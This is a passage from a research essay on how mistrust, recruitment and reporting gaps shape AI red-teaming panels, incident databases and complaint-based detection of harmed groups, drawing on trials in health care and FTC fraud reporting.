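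People with the worst experiences of discrimination may know most about it, but they may also be the people a responsible organiser has to screen out. Better recruitment can't remove this dilemma, and their absence from the panel would be a result of the screening, not of mistrust.

### Open public exercises

Some organisers have tried to widen the pool of testers by opening enrolment to the public. In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an online exercise, with help from the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, as part of its pilot programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the event.

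Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Some of the highest scorers then joined an in-person exercise at a cybersecurity conference, where they tested office software.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that such events supply a diverse group of capable testers. Their short account doesn't support this with figures on participants' race, age, income or education, or on the failures participants found. The organisers specifically invited AI researchers, cybersecurity professionals, lawyers, software engineers and policymakers, so specialists were probably far more common in the pool than in the general population. Choosing the second team by score would have favoured people with technical skill again.

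The 457 people who enrolled were about two in every million US adults. Most of the others had probably never heard of the exercise, so their absence isn't evidence of mistrust. The scenarios also limited what a wider pool could contribute. A tester with diabetes might notice dangerous meal advice that others would miss, but Ruth's experience would help little in finding film spoilers.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, worked with the same nonprofit on a challenge covering nine countries and languages in late 2024. Participants looked for cultural and linguistic bias, both online and in person. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the exercise produced useful data for building new tests, but they don't report the number of participants, their backgrounds or the detailed results. Working in nine languages should reveal failures that an English-speaking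 panel would miss, but it doesn't ensure that poorer or more mistrustful people in each country take part.

Neither exercise provides evidence that open enrolment produces a representative pool. Removing entry requirements helps only people who hear about the event, have the time and want to come.

### Reasons to stay away

Most of the evidence on why people might avoid red-teaming comes from people who have done it or organised it. This evidence can identify possible deterrents, but not how many people they deter. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people, mostly in 2023, and observations of three public events.

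One deterrent to testing is legal risk. In the United States, people who test a commercial model without permission can lose their accounts or be sued for breaking the terms of service, even if they act in good faith. People who avoid testing for this reason mistrust the company in the sense used here, and their mistrust may be justified.

Testers under contract have permission to test, but they usually sign confidentiality agreements. Singh and colleagues found that some contractors chose not to tell the company about a safety problem because they might later want to write about it publicly. A company can therefore recruit the right person and still not learn what that person found.

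Testers also doubt that their work makes a difference. One interviewee said it was unclear whether a company had changed anything after a red-teaming exercise he took part in. Singh and colleagues report that organisations rarely told outside consultants how they had dealt with the problems the consultants found. Even if a company has fixed every problem, testers who never hear back have little reason to believe it has.

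Mistrust doesn't always stop people from taking part. At a public contest during DEF CON, a hacker conference, a community college student joined in even though she worried that companies were "just harvesting data" from participants who might not understand what they were giving away.

Bias-bounty contests also raise the problem of who judges the findings. The company usually scores entries against criteria it has already chosen. Several organisers of the group Queer in AI entered Twitter's 2021 bounty and were disappointed that its criteria missed common harms to queer people. They then held a workshop at a 2022 conference, where nine teams of about three to five people criticised and redesigned such contests.

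In *Bound by the Bounty*, Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) argue that communities should own the bounties and be able to reject an AI system altogether, as well as suggest repairs. They warn that without that power, a bounty can make a company look responsible while changing little.

Six of the nine teams raised risks from taking part in bounties. For example, a queer person might fear that entering a contest about harms to queer people would reveal their sexuality. The paper's abstract instead emphasises objections to the ownership, incentives and effectiveness of bounties, although only two teams discussed ownership and incentives, and three discussed effectiveness. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that people who joined the workshop were comfortable being seen near queer spaces. The participants were also English speakers with technical knowledge and the means to attend a conference,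 so people with stronger reasons to stay away were probably missing from this study too.

Even if a tester reports a harm, later tests may not include it. Developers often reuse datasets of red-teaming prompts to check new models. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create, reuse or evaluate these datasets. They conclude that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook who the user is and the context in which the harm occurs. If a dataset has no category for wrong advice to benefits claimants, a developer who reuses it will repeat the omission, regardless of who was on the original panel.

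There is less evidence on unpaid work. Singh and colleagues note that volunteers and crowd-workers cost less than specialists. An academic they interviewed pointed out that red-teaming contracts are temporary and carry no employment benefits, which mattered less to her because she had a salary. People on low incomes are probably the least able to give up a weekend for a contest, whatever they think of its sponsor.

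### Mistrust, skill and time

Fear of a lawsuit or of data harvesting is a form of mistrust, unlike a lack of time or skill. A participant at a community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told Singh and colleagues that most people there were beginners and that the task could overwhelm them. But most of Kim and colleagues' participants, who included students and graduates of social work, animation and business, found failures after 20 minutes of training. A short lesson may be enough for finding harms that people know from their own lives, but it would not prepare anyone to find a flaw in a model's computer security.

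Mistrust could also lead people to join red-teaming, since someone who expects a chatbot to treat her group badly has a motive to test it. Many of Kim and colleagues' participants joined to learn about AI's hidden dangers. An artist whom Singh and colleagues interviewed listed mistrust of technology among the useful things ordinary users bring to testing.

The effect probably depends on whom or what people mistrust. If Ruth doubted only the chatbot, she might enjoy proving it wrong. If she thought the company would bury her findings or use her personal details against her, she would have a reason to refuse. Her refusal would matter more in red-teaming than in rating recipes, because the experience that made her mistrustful would also help her find the failure.

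### The case for small expert teams

Some practitioners think the push for public participation undervalues expertise. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees complained that companies recruit people with no training in testing and then treat their results as valid. Security testers know how systems fail and can investigate a weakness in depth, and doctors can recognise dangerous medical advice that sounds sensible to most people. A small team is also easier to trust with an unreleased model.

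Larger pools of testers can waste effort. Anthropic found that some crowd-workers submitted many nearly identical attempts to earn money faster. It also found that community exercises tend to uncover general types of harm rather than clear threats in high-risk areas. For a risk such as help with biological weapons, a few specialists will find more problems than a thousand members of the public would, and organisers have good reason not to share the findings widely.

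The argument is weaker when people disagree about what counts as harm. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't leak passwords, so the tester's background matters little there, but it matters more when testing for stereotypes. One of the security practitioners interviewed said that "it is really hard to offend me" and that he didn't know how to anticipate what would offend people unlike him. Another interviewee argued that because anyone can use a chatbot, experts may be less representative of its users than members of the public are.

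AI models can also generate far more tests than people can. In 2023, an interviewee doubted that automated testing would ever cover as much as human testers do, but models have improved so much since then that this view needs new evidence. A model might well know the rules on benefits appeals, for example, but a person still has to decide which failures matter. *STAR* found that, for hate speech, this judgment depends partly on who makes it.

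The results of *STAR* suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Outsiders with clear instructions did about as well as insiders, so people like Ruth could propose what to test and judge the answers while specialists ran the tests. People with little time would then spend fewer hours on the work and would not have to provoke insults against themselves, though they would still have to read some of the answers.

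## AI incident reports: whose harms are recorded

Red-teaming can only catch failures that a tester thinks to look for. Other failures are discovered after they have hurt somebody, and some of these are recorded in public incident databases. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. By mid-2026 the first listed 1,460 incidents, and the second listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Both rely mainly on news reports, so a victim usually appears in them only if a journalist has written about the case.

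### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass to enter an AI incident database. Ruth's lost benefits show how each filter works.

- **Detection.** Somebody has to be able to notice the harm. Ruth noticed when the money stopped.
- **Attribution.** Somebody has to recognise that AI caused it. Ruth might have blamed a clerk.
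- **Recording.** A record has to exist and survive, such as her appeal file.
- **Disclosure.** The record has to reach someone who will report it, such as a journalist or a lawyer.
- **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report.
- **Scope.** The event has to fit the database's definition. An editor might decide that the program that flagged Ruth was a simple set of rules and not AI.

The losses multiply:

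recorded incidents = harms × the share that passes each of the six filters

If half of all harms passed each of the six filters, only 1.6% would reach the database. If mistrust then made victims half as likely to disclose the harm, the figure would fall to 0.8%, and removing the mistrust would only bring it back to 1.6%. The filters aren't independent, since a victim with a good lawyer will get through several of them more easily.

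Mistrust could also either increase or decrease the number of harms recorded. Someone who mistrusts an AI company but trusts the courts may skip the company's complaint form and sue, which makes news. Someone who mistrusts companies, courts and journalists alike will probably do nothing. A database built from news reports would then include the first person's complaint but not the second's.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and they affect well-resourced English speakers. A typical case is a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral in the United States. Their example of a harm that goes unrecorded is a credit-scoring model penalising certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single borrower can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone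 having named the problem.

### Who sends in the reports

The OECD monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news service, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a case that stays in the news for months can appear as several incidents.

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit links, which human editors review. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors who corresponded with the database said they submitted articles they came across by chance, though some searched for cases.

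*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in this database and the 4,743 reports attached to them. The number of reports per incident ranged from one to 58. Richards and colleagues found that one prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident, so a high number does not necessarily indicate public concern. One such submitter told the researchers they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how much time a volunteer has.

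Most submitters had sent one report, but a few had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors of the database. Because of this unequal participation, the database's contents depend mainly on which news a small group of people reads. For example, it contains seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, but Richards and colleagues caution that the attention to police technology may reflect the editors' interests.

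The database can still show what kinds of people get into the news as victims of AI. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) used a language model to identify 1,513 harmed subjects in 5,300 reports. Age and political identity featured about as often as race and gender. Harm was amplified up to threefold for particular combinations of traits, namely adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. Political elites may be prominent more because journalists readily cover incidents such as a faked video of a senator than because they suffer most from AI, which is a reason for caution about the other two groups as well.

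People deciding whether to report an incident also see few companies respond. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses from the system's developer or user, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% didn't meet the database's definition of a response. Many instead recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators.

### What news reports miss

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) analyzes 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from a similar collection called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Every incident reached these databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account.

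The researchers did not record who first raised the alarm, so many cases may have begun with a child telling a parent. Any lack of direct reports from children may also have causes other than mistrust, since few teenagers know how to reach a regulator. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so a report button inside it would not have helped them.

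Of the 1,331 incidents, 447 involved sexualised images and sexual exploitation, while only 79 involved addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexual harms are the bigger problem. Police and reporters can point to an image, whereas a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never produce a reportable event.

Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases with an outside estimate of how often chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who sought support. After they removed duplicates and general commentary, the OECD monitor contained one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. They estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, based on OpenAI's published figures and estimates of how many people use chatbots.

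The news cases involved actual injuries or deaths, while the estimate counts conversations. The estimate is also probably too high, because OpenAI measured how often its models gave bad answers in especially difficult conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to all conversations on the subject. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the databases would still have missed nearly every case.

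A rising count is hard to interpret without knowing how much use has grown. In the same estimates, conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third even though the total amount of harm grew.

### Finding harmed groups from individual reports

Incident databases compiled from news reports can't show which groups an AI system harms most, because nobody knows how many people in each group were exposed to it or what share of each group's cases made the news. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies instead on people's reports of their own experience with one particular system, such as a lender's mortgage software. The method also requires data on what share of the system's users belongs to each group.

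The method is to look for groups that file more than their share of reports. If people over 65 are 10% of a lender's applicants but send 17.5% of the complaints, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. The lender may treat them worse, or they may complain more readily. Dai and colleagues worked out how much of the over-representation must reflect worse treatment once the analyst has allowed for differences in how readily groups complain.

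Write *G* for membership of the group and *R* for making a report. By Bayes' rule:

share of reports / share of users = P(G given R) / P(G) = P(R given G) / P(R)

The right-hand side is the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. Each reporting rate equals the rate of harm multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports per harm. Calling that ratio ρ for all users and ρ_G for the group gives:

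share of reports / share of users = (ρ_G / ρ) × relative risk

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Rearranging:

relative risk = (share of reports / share of users) / (ρ_G / ρ)

If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, the numerator is at least β. If its report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the average, the denominator is at most *b*. So:

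relative risk ≥ β / b

In the example, suppose the analyst is confident that older applicants make at most 25% more reports per harm than the average applicant. Their relative risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4, so the lender harms them at least 40% more often than average. The analyst can observe β but has to assume *b*, because the reports alone can't confirm it.

Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who checks for over-representation after every report will sooner or later see it by chance. The best of the three tests that Dai and colleagues tried deals with this by placing an imaginary bet, with a starting stake of 1, that each group is over-represented. Suppose the group is 10% of users and β is 2, so the test checks whether it supplies more than 20% of reports. With a moderate bet, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it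 by 0.9. If the group supplies 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 1 and the stake shouldn't grow. If it supplies more, the stake tends to grow. The test adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

The test raises an alarm when the stake exceeds the number of groups divided by the false-alarm rate the analyst will accept. With 29 groups and a rate of 10%, that limit is 290. The stake in a bet with no advantage has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever growing that large, so the chance of any false alarm among the 29 groups is at most 10%, however long the analyst keeps checking.

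### Two tests on real data

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. With β set at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May.

This result came quickly, though the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for. The vaccine system also depends less on patients' willingness to report than an AI complaint form would, because doctors and manufacturers have to file reports too. Race was missing from the data, so the method couldn't have found a racial disparity. An AI developer would face the same problem if people who mistrusted it left demographic questions blank.

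The second test used applicants whom three large US mortgage lenders had turned down in 2019. The harm was being refused despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. With β at 1.2, the betting test first flagged a group after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on the assumption. The groups it flagged first had suffered the harm 65% to 70% more often than average. With β at 1.8, this took about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints.

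The simulated applicants' willingness to complain depended only on their finances. The simulation therefore left out the case that matters most for mistrust, in which one racial group is more reluctant to complain than another in the same financial position.

### When the most harmed group looks safest

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 20% of them belong to a group that it harms twice as often as everyone else.

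| | Group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Rate of harm | 2% | 1% |
| People harmed | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of harms reported | 3.9% | 10% |
| Reports | 156 | 800 |

The group's rate of harm is 2%, against an average of 1.2%, a relative risk of 1.67. But it supplies only 156 of the 956 reports (16.3%), which is 0.82 times its share of users, so the reports make it look safer than average.

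The 3.9% figure is only an illustration, based on the 61% gap Raval found in US fraud complaints. Nobody has measured the gap for AI, and it may be smaller or larger.

The group would look exactly average if its members reported 5% of harms, half the rate of everyone else. Even at 6%, a test with β set at 1.2 would have no reason to flag it:

| Share of harms the group reports | Its share of all reports | Share of reports / share of users |
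|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.3% | 1.67 |
| 7% | 25.9% | 1.30 |
| 6% | 23.1% | 1.15 |
| 5% | 20.0% | 1.00 |
| 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.82 |

As with the vote on stopped benefits, a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

Dai and colleagues' formula still holds here. The group makes 0.49 times as many reports per harm as the average user, and dividing 0.82 by 0.49 gives the correct relative risk of 1.67. But the analyst would have to know the 0.49. An analyst who assumed only that the group didn't report more readily than average would set *b* at 1 and conclude that its relative risk was at least 0.82, which is true but doesn't show whether its risk is above average. Because the method is designed to prevent false alarms about groups that report a lot, an alarm should be taken seriously, but the lack of one is little evidence that a group that may be underreporting is not at higher risk.

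To find the problem, the developer needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on reports, just as gunshot detectors recorded gunfire whether or not anyone called emergency services. If the harm shows up in chat records, checking those of about 2,300 randomly chosen users from the group and as many from outside it would give the developer roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 2% and 1%.

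### Who has to report by law

Legislators have begun to require incident reports from AI companies, which could reduce the dependence on victims and volunteers.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
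| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | From January 2027 |

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moved the obligations for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into products covered by other EU safety laws to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers three sections of the Act's third chapter. The incident reporting duty in Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so it was not formally postponed. But the delayed sections include the rules that decide which systems are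 high-risk, so until those rules apply, Article 73 should bind few providers, if any.

If Ruth lived in the EU, the software that stopped her benefits would probably count as high-risk under EU law. She might still wait a long time for that law to help her, because systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to Orrick.

Even when the duty to report falls on the provider rather than the victim, the provider can only report what it hears about, so someone still has to speak up first. Under the text quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident, and within 15 days of the provider or the organisation using the system becoming aware of the incident. If Ruth gave up without appealing, or a clerk quietly restored her payments, those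 15 days might never begin.

The public has some ways to report directly. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, but a person who has been harmed may not know which rule the company broke. SB 53, as enacted, provides for a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but Ruth's case would be far too small to qualify. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Mengesha and colleagues overlook this rule when they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York requires AI incident reports.

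Outsiders may learn little from any of these laws. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities and don't have to be combined or published, and that the two state laws don't require public disclosure either. Researchers therefore couldn't use the reports to run a test like Dai and colleagues'. In June 2026, members of the US House introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define AI incidents and create a path to federal reporting.

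Companies already hold much of the data such a test would need in user complaints and bug reports. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that fear of lawsuits stops them from sharing it. A plaintiff's lawyer could use a frank account of what went wrong against the company. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. So companies have their own reasons to mistrust the institutions that receive incident reports.

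Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few systems work well for both learning and punishment. They suggest a separate system for each purpose and separate channels for different groups of reporters. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. A single form on an AI company's website is unlikely to suit a frightened teenager, a benefits claimant and an engineer equally well.

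### Reports from staff

Employees may know about a failure long before any user does, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it in the wrong way, or fear that they will.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

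The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and still frighten employees who see it do so. But the letter is evidence only of what three dismissed employees expect their former colleagues to do, not that anyone has stayed silent. To find out, someone would have to compare how many concerns OpenAI's staff raised before and after October, and survey them anonymously about concerns they didn't raise.

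Evidence from other industries is suggestive but indirect. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, while voluntary reporting in hospitals misses most of the events that harm patients. Fear could explain much of that difference, because nobody blames a pilot for hitting a bird, while a nurse who reports a medication error may be reporting her own mistake. But a collision is also much harder to overlook than a slightly wrong dose.

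McGregor credits aviation's reporting record to a culture that treats a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. Richards and colleagues note that aviation also has specialist investigators who examine accidents in detail. We therefore can't tell from aviation's success how much the absence of blame contributes. Confidentiality and immunity for people who report incidents are the obvious remedies to test.

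Whistleblowers already have some legal protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. SB 53, as enacted, forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who warn the authorities or their managers of a catastrophic danger. That protection may not cover conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, and employees who aren't sure whether the law covers them have good reason to say nothing.

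## Trials of trust-building measures, and what AI projects have measured

People who mistrust an institution might still take part if someone they trust asks them, if it becomes easier or safer, or if they keep some control over what they contribute. Asking people how they feel about such a measure is easier than recording what they do, but a trial in Oakland, California, shows that the two can give very different results.

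### Who asks

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, tested whether Black men accept more preventive care from Black doctors. In the autumn and winter of 2017–18, field staff recruited 1,374 men, mostly in Black barbershops, and gave them coupons for a free health check at a temporary clinic. Men who came received $50, plus a free ride if they needed one.

At the clinic, each man sat alone with a tablet that randomly assigned him a Black or non-Black doctor and showed him the doctor's photograph. He chose from four tests, two of which needed a finger prick of blood, and then decided whether he wanted a flu shot. Next he met the doctor, who encouraged him to accept all the tests and the flu shot, and he could change his choices. Six Black and eight non-Black doctors, all men, saw the 637 men who completed the study.

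The photograph did not change what the men chose, but after the meeting, men with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to take up the services. The gap was 20 points for the diabetes blood test and 26 points for the cholesterol blood test. Non-Black doctors also persuaded some men to accept the simpler checks, but only Black doctors increased demand for the services that involved blood or a needle.

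On the feedback forms, men rated both groups of doctors about 4.8 out of 5, and 99% said they would recommend their doctor to a friend. A researcher who measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the doctor's race didn't matter.

With only 14 doctors, the study might have hired six unusually persuasive Black doctors by luck. Alsan and colleagues therefore compared every possible group of six doctors with the remaining eight, 3,003 groupings in all. Only about 1% of these groupings showed a difference in raising demand for the blood tests and flu shot as large as the actual difference between the Black doctors and the other eight.

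The reason the Black doctors did better is less clear. The researchers favour better communication as the explanation. Men were 10 percentage points more likely to discuss health issues with Black doctors, but the standard error is 15 points, so this is weak evidence. The effect of having a Black doctor also seemed to be about 5 points larger for each step up a three-point mistrust scale, but this could also be chance. The best sign that trust mattered comes from 50 men who said they would "not at all" trust doctors to make decisions for them. Having a Black doctor increased their use of the invasive services by 14 points more than it did among men who trusted doctors completely.

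Just over half of the men with coupons came to the clinic. They learned who their doctor was only after they arrived, so the trial can't show whether a Black doctor would have brought in more men. The trial also measured choices on a single day. The researchers' estimate that Black doctors could close 19% of the gap in cardiovascular deaths between Black and white men assumes that men who test positive get treatment and keep to it.

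The result suggests that an AI developer may achieve little by putting pictures of a diverse team on an invitation. Ruth, the home-care aide, might respond better to someone like her who could answer her questions. But the Oakland doctors were offering the men care that would benefit them, and Ruth may see no such benefit in rating a chatbot's answers.

### Who took part before

People may also judge a project by who joined it earlier. In *Representation and Extrapolation*, Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues (2022) presented evidence about a new drug to 275 Black and white patients with high blood pressure. A real trial had tested the drug at two sites with different shares of Black participants. The researchers varied which share patients saw but kept the drug's reported effect the same.

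Black patients who saw the more representative trial were 20 percentage points more likely to say the drug would work as well for them as it had in the trial. In a similar experiment, Black patients who saw a representative trial were more likely to say they wanted to join future trials, and they rated the researchers as more trustworthy. The trial's make-up had no significant effect on white patients.

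The researchers' explanation is that people learn more from results for people like themselves, although each extra participant from their group adds less than the one before. In a simplified version, a patient who starts out thinking the drug won't help people like her, and ignores results for other groups, would expect this benefit:

expected benefit = reported benefit × m / (m + k)

Here *m* is the number of participants from her group and *k* measures how strong her doubt is. Suppose the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and *k* is 50. She would expect a fall of 1.7 points with 10 participants from her group, 5 points with 50, and 8 points with 200.

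This can become self-perpetuating. People who have seen little benefit from past research expect little from new research, so they cost more to recruit, and the next trial again includes few of them. The researchers argue that the same cycle can arise wherever people decide whether to take part. It resembles the proposed loop in which people stop using and correcting voice software that misunderstands them.

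The evidence for the cycle is weaker than the evidence for its first step, because the patients only said they would like to join a trial. In a parallel experiment, doctors were more willing to prescribe drugs tested on more Black patients. Their responses correlated with how much they later donated to campaigns for wider trial participation, but doctors' donations are weak evidence of whether patients would enrol.

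The same researchers compared US HIV/AIDS trials, where Black patients are well represented, with cancer trials, where they are not. Both fields have large networks with substantial federal funding. The HIV networks involved affected communities from the design stage and placed sites in and around safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients without insurance. The comparison is useful but limited, because HIV and cancer differ in many other ways, and a nearby site also helps people who trust researchers but can't travel.

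An AI developer could copy the experiment by telling a random subset of the people it invites who its existing annotators are. But if few annotators resembled the people it wanted to recruit, this information might put them off. The developer would then need to recruit an initial group of them another way.

### Payment

In the Oakland trial, some randomly selected men also saw an offer on the tablet of $5 or $10 for choosing the flu shot. The $5 offer raised the share who chose it by 19 percentage points, and the $10 offer raised it by 30.

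Of the men who had chosen a shot that came with a payment, 26% of those with a non-Black doctor and 18% of those with a Black doctor declined it when they met the doctor. Many said they had a medical reason. The tablet had told them they would be paid even if a medical problem ruled out the shot, so a reluctant man could cite one and still be paid.

Black doctors also persuaded about a quarter of the men who had turned down both the money and the shot. Payment and a trusted person therefore each persuaded some people whom the other did not.

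Something similar could happen in annotation if a developer doubled what it pays annotators. More people who are mistrustful might sign up, but some might hide their real opinions. Counting only sign-ups would overstate the benefit of the higher pay. The developer should also compare how candid people's ratings are at each level of pay, for instance by asking some of them to rate anonymously.

### Making it easier to report

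The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, redesigned its website to get more people to report fraud. On the old site, people read early on that the agency could not resolve individual complaints. They then went through seven steps and could describe what had happened only at the sixth. In usability tests, people said the process was too long and felt the FTC didn't care about them.

The new site has two steps and lets people tell their story in the first step. Its home page has the slogan "Report to help fight fraud!" above a drawing of a neighbourhood. The redesign therefore combined easier reporting with a message meant to convince people that reporting was worthwhile.

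Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice*, measured the effect with a regression discontinuity, a method that looks for a sudden jump at a known date. The FTC switched to the new site on 22 October 2020 without announcing it in advance. They compared the 60 days on either side:

log of daily complaints = β × after + trend before + trend after + day of the week + error

"After" is 1 from the day of the switch and 0 before it, so β is the size of the jump. The researchers report the estimate of 0.282 as a 28% rise in completed online complaints, but the exact conversion from the log scale is about 33%.

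This was not a randomized trial, but the jump is hard to explain without the website change. Complaints made to the FTC by phone, to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and to the Better Business Bureaus did not change significantly. The number of visitors to the site didn't rise, so a press release on the day of the switch probably doesn't explain the jump. The share of visitors who finished a complaint rose by 7 percentage points.

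The redesign therefore helped people who were already willing to visit a government website. People who stayed away because they expected the agency to ignore them or misuse their personal information could not have seen the shorter form or the slogan.

Most people don't tell the FTC their race, so the researchers estimated it from names, and then again from names and postcodes together.

| Group | Rise in complaints, using names | Rise in complaints, using names and postcodes |
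|---|---|---|
| White | 31% | 32% |
| Black | 27% | 20% |
| Latino | 24% | 22% |
| Asian | 34% | 33% |

The differences between groups are fairly small and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the racial gap closed. Raval's earlier estimate implied that if an area with no Black residents has 10 complaints per 1,000 victims, a similar area with only Black residents has about 4. If complaints rise by 31% in the first area and 27% in the second, the rates become 13.1 and 5.1. The total is 30% higher, but the second area's rate falls from 40% to 39% of the first's. Complaints in the second area would have had to more than triple to match the first area's new rate.

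However, Grosz and Raval conclude from another measure that the new site drew more complaints from places that seldom complained. Raval's correction gives more weight to complaints from low-reporting postcodes, and the average complaint's weight rose by about 9% after the redesign. But the share of people who gave their postcode also rose by 9 percentage points, so some of the apparent change may have come from people who would have complained anyway but would have left their postcode blank on the old site.

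Grosz and Raval think the persistent racial gap supports Raval's view that alienation, rather than inconvenience, keeps many Black and Latino victims from complaining. This is plausible, but the redesign was also meant to reduce alienation by telling people that reporting would protect their community. Either a slogan is too weak to do that, or the people who most needed convincing never reached the page.

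A redesign like this can be enough for an AI developer that wants to find faults, because more reports are useful no matter who sends them. But if the developer wants to know which users its product harms most, more reports with the same gap in who sends them won't help, and may mislead because they look more authoritative.

### Local mediators in World Wide Dishes

Several AI projects have tried to involve people whom ordinary recruitment misses. They describe their methods in detail, but three recent ones had no comparison group, so they can't show how many people would have taken part without the measures they used.

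World Wide Dishes is a dataset of text and pictures about food. Its organisers built it because web data often obscures regional differences. One large dataset, for example, listed a single dish called "pottage" for eight African countries that each have their own version. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Human Labour of Data Work* how local "community ambassadors" recruited contributors, mainly in Africa. Contributors were not paid. By the end of a month-long campaign in April 2024, the dataset contained 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages.

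The ambassadors removed many practical barriers. They asked for a website that worked on slow mobile networks, and 62% of contributors used a phone. They warned that people could read the translated consent form without understanding it, so the organisers wrote a shorter one. When contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo couldn't get online, an ambassador filled in the form for them.

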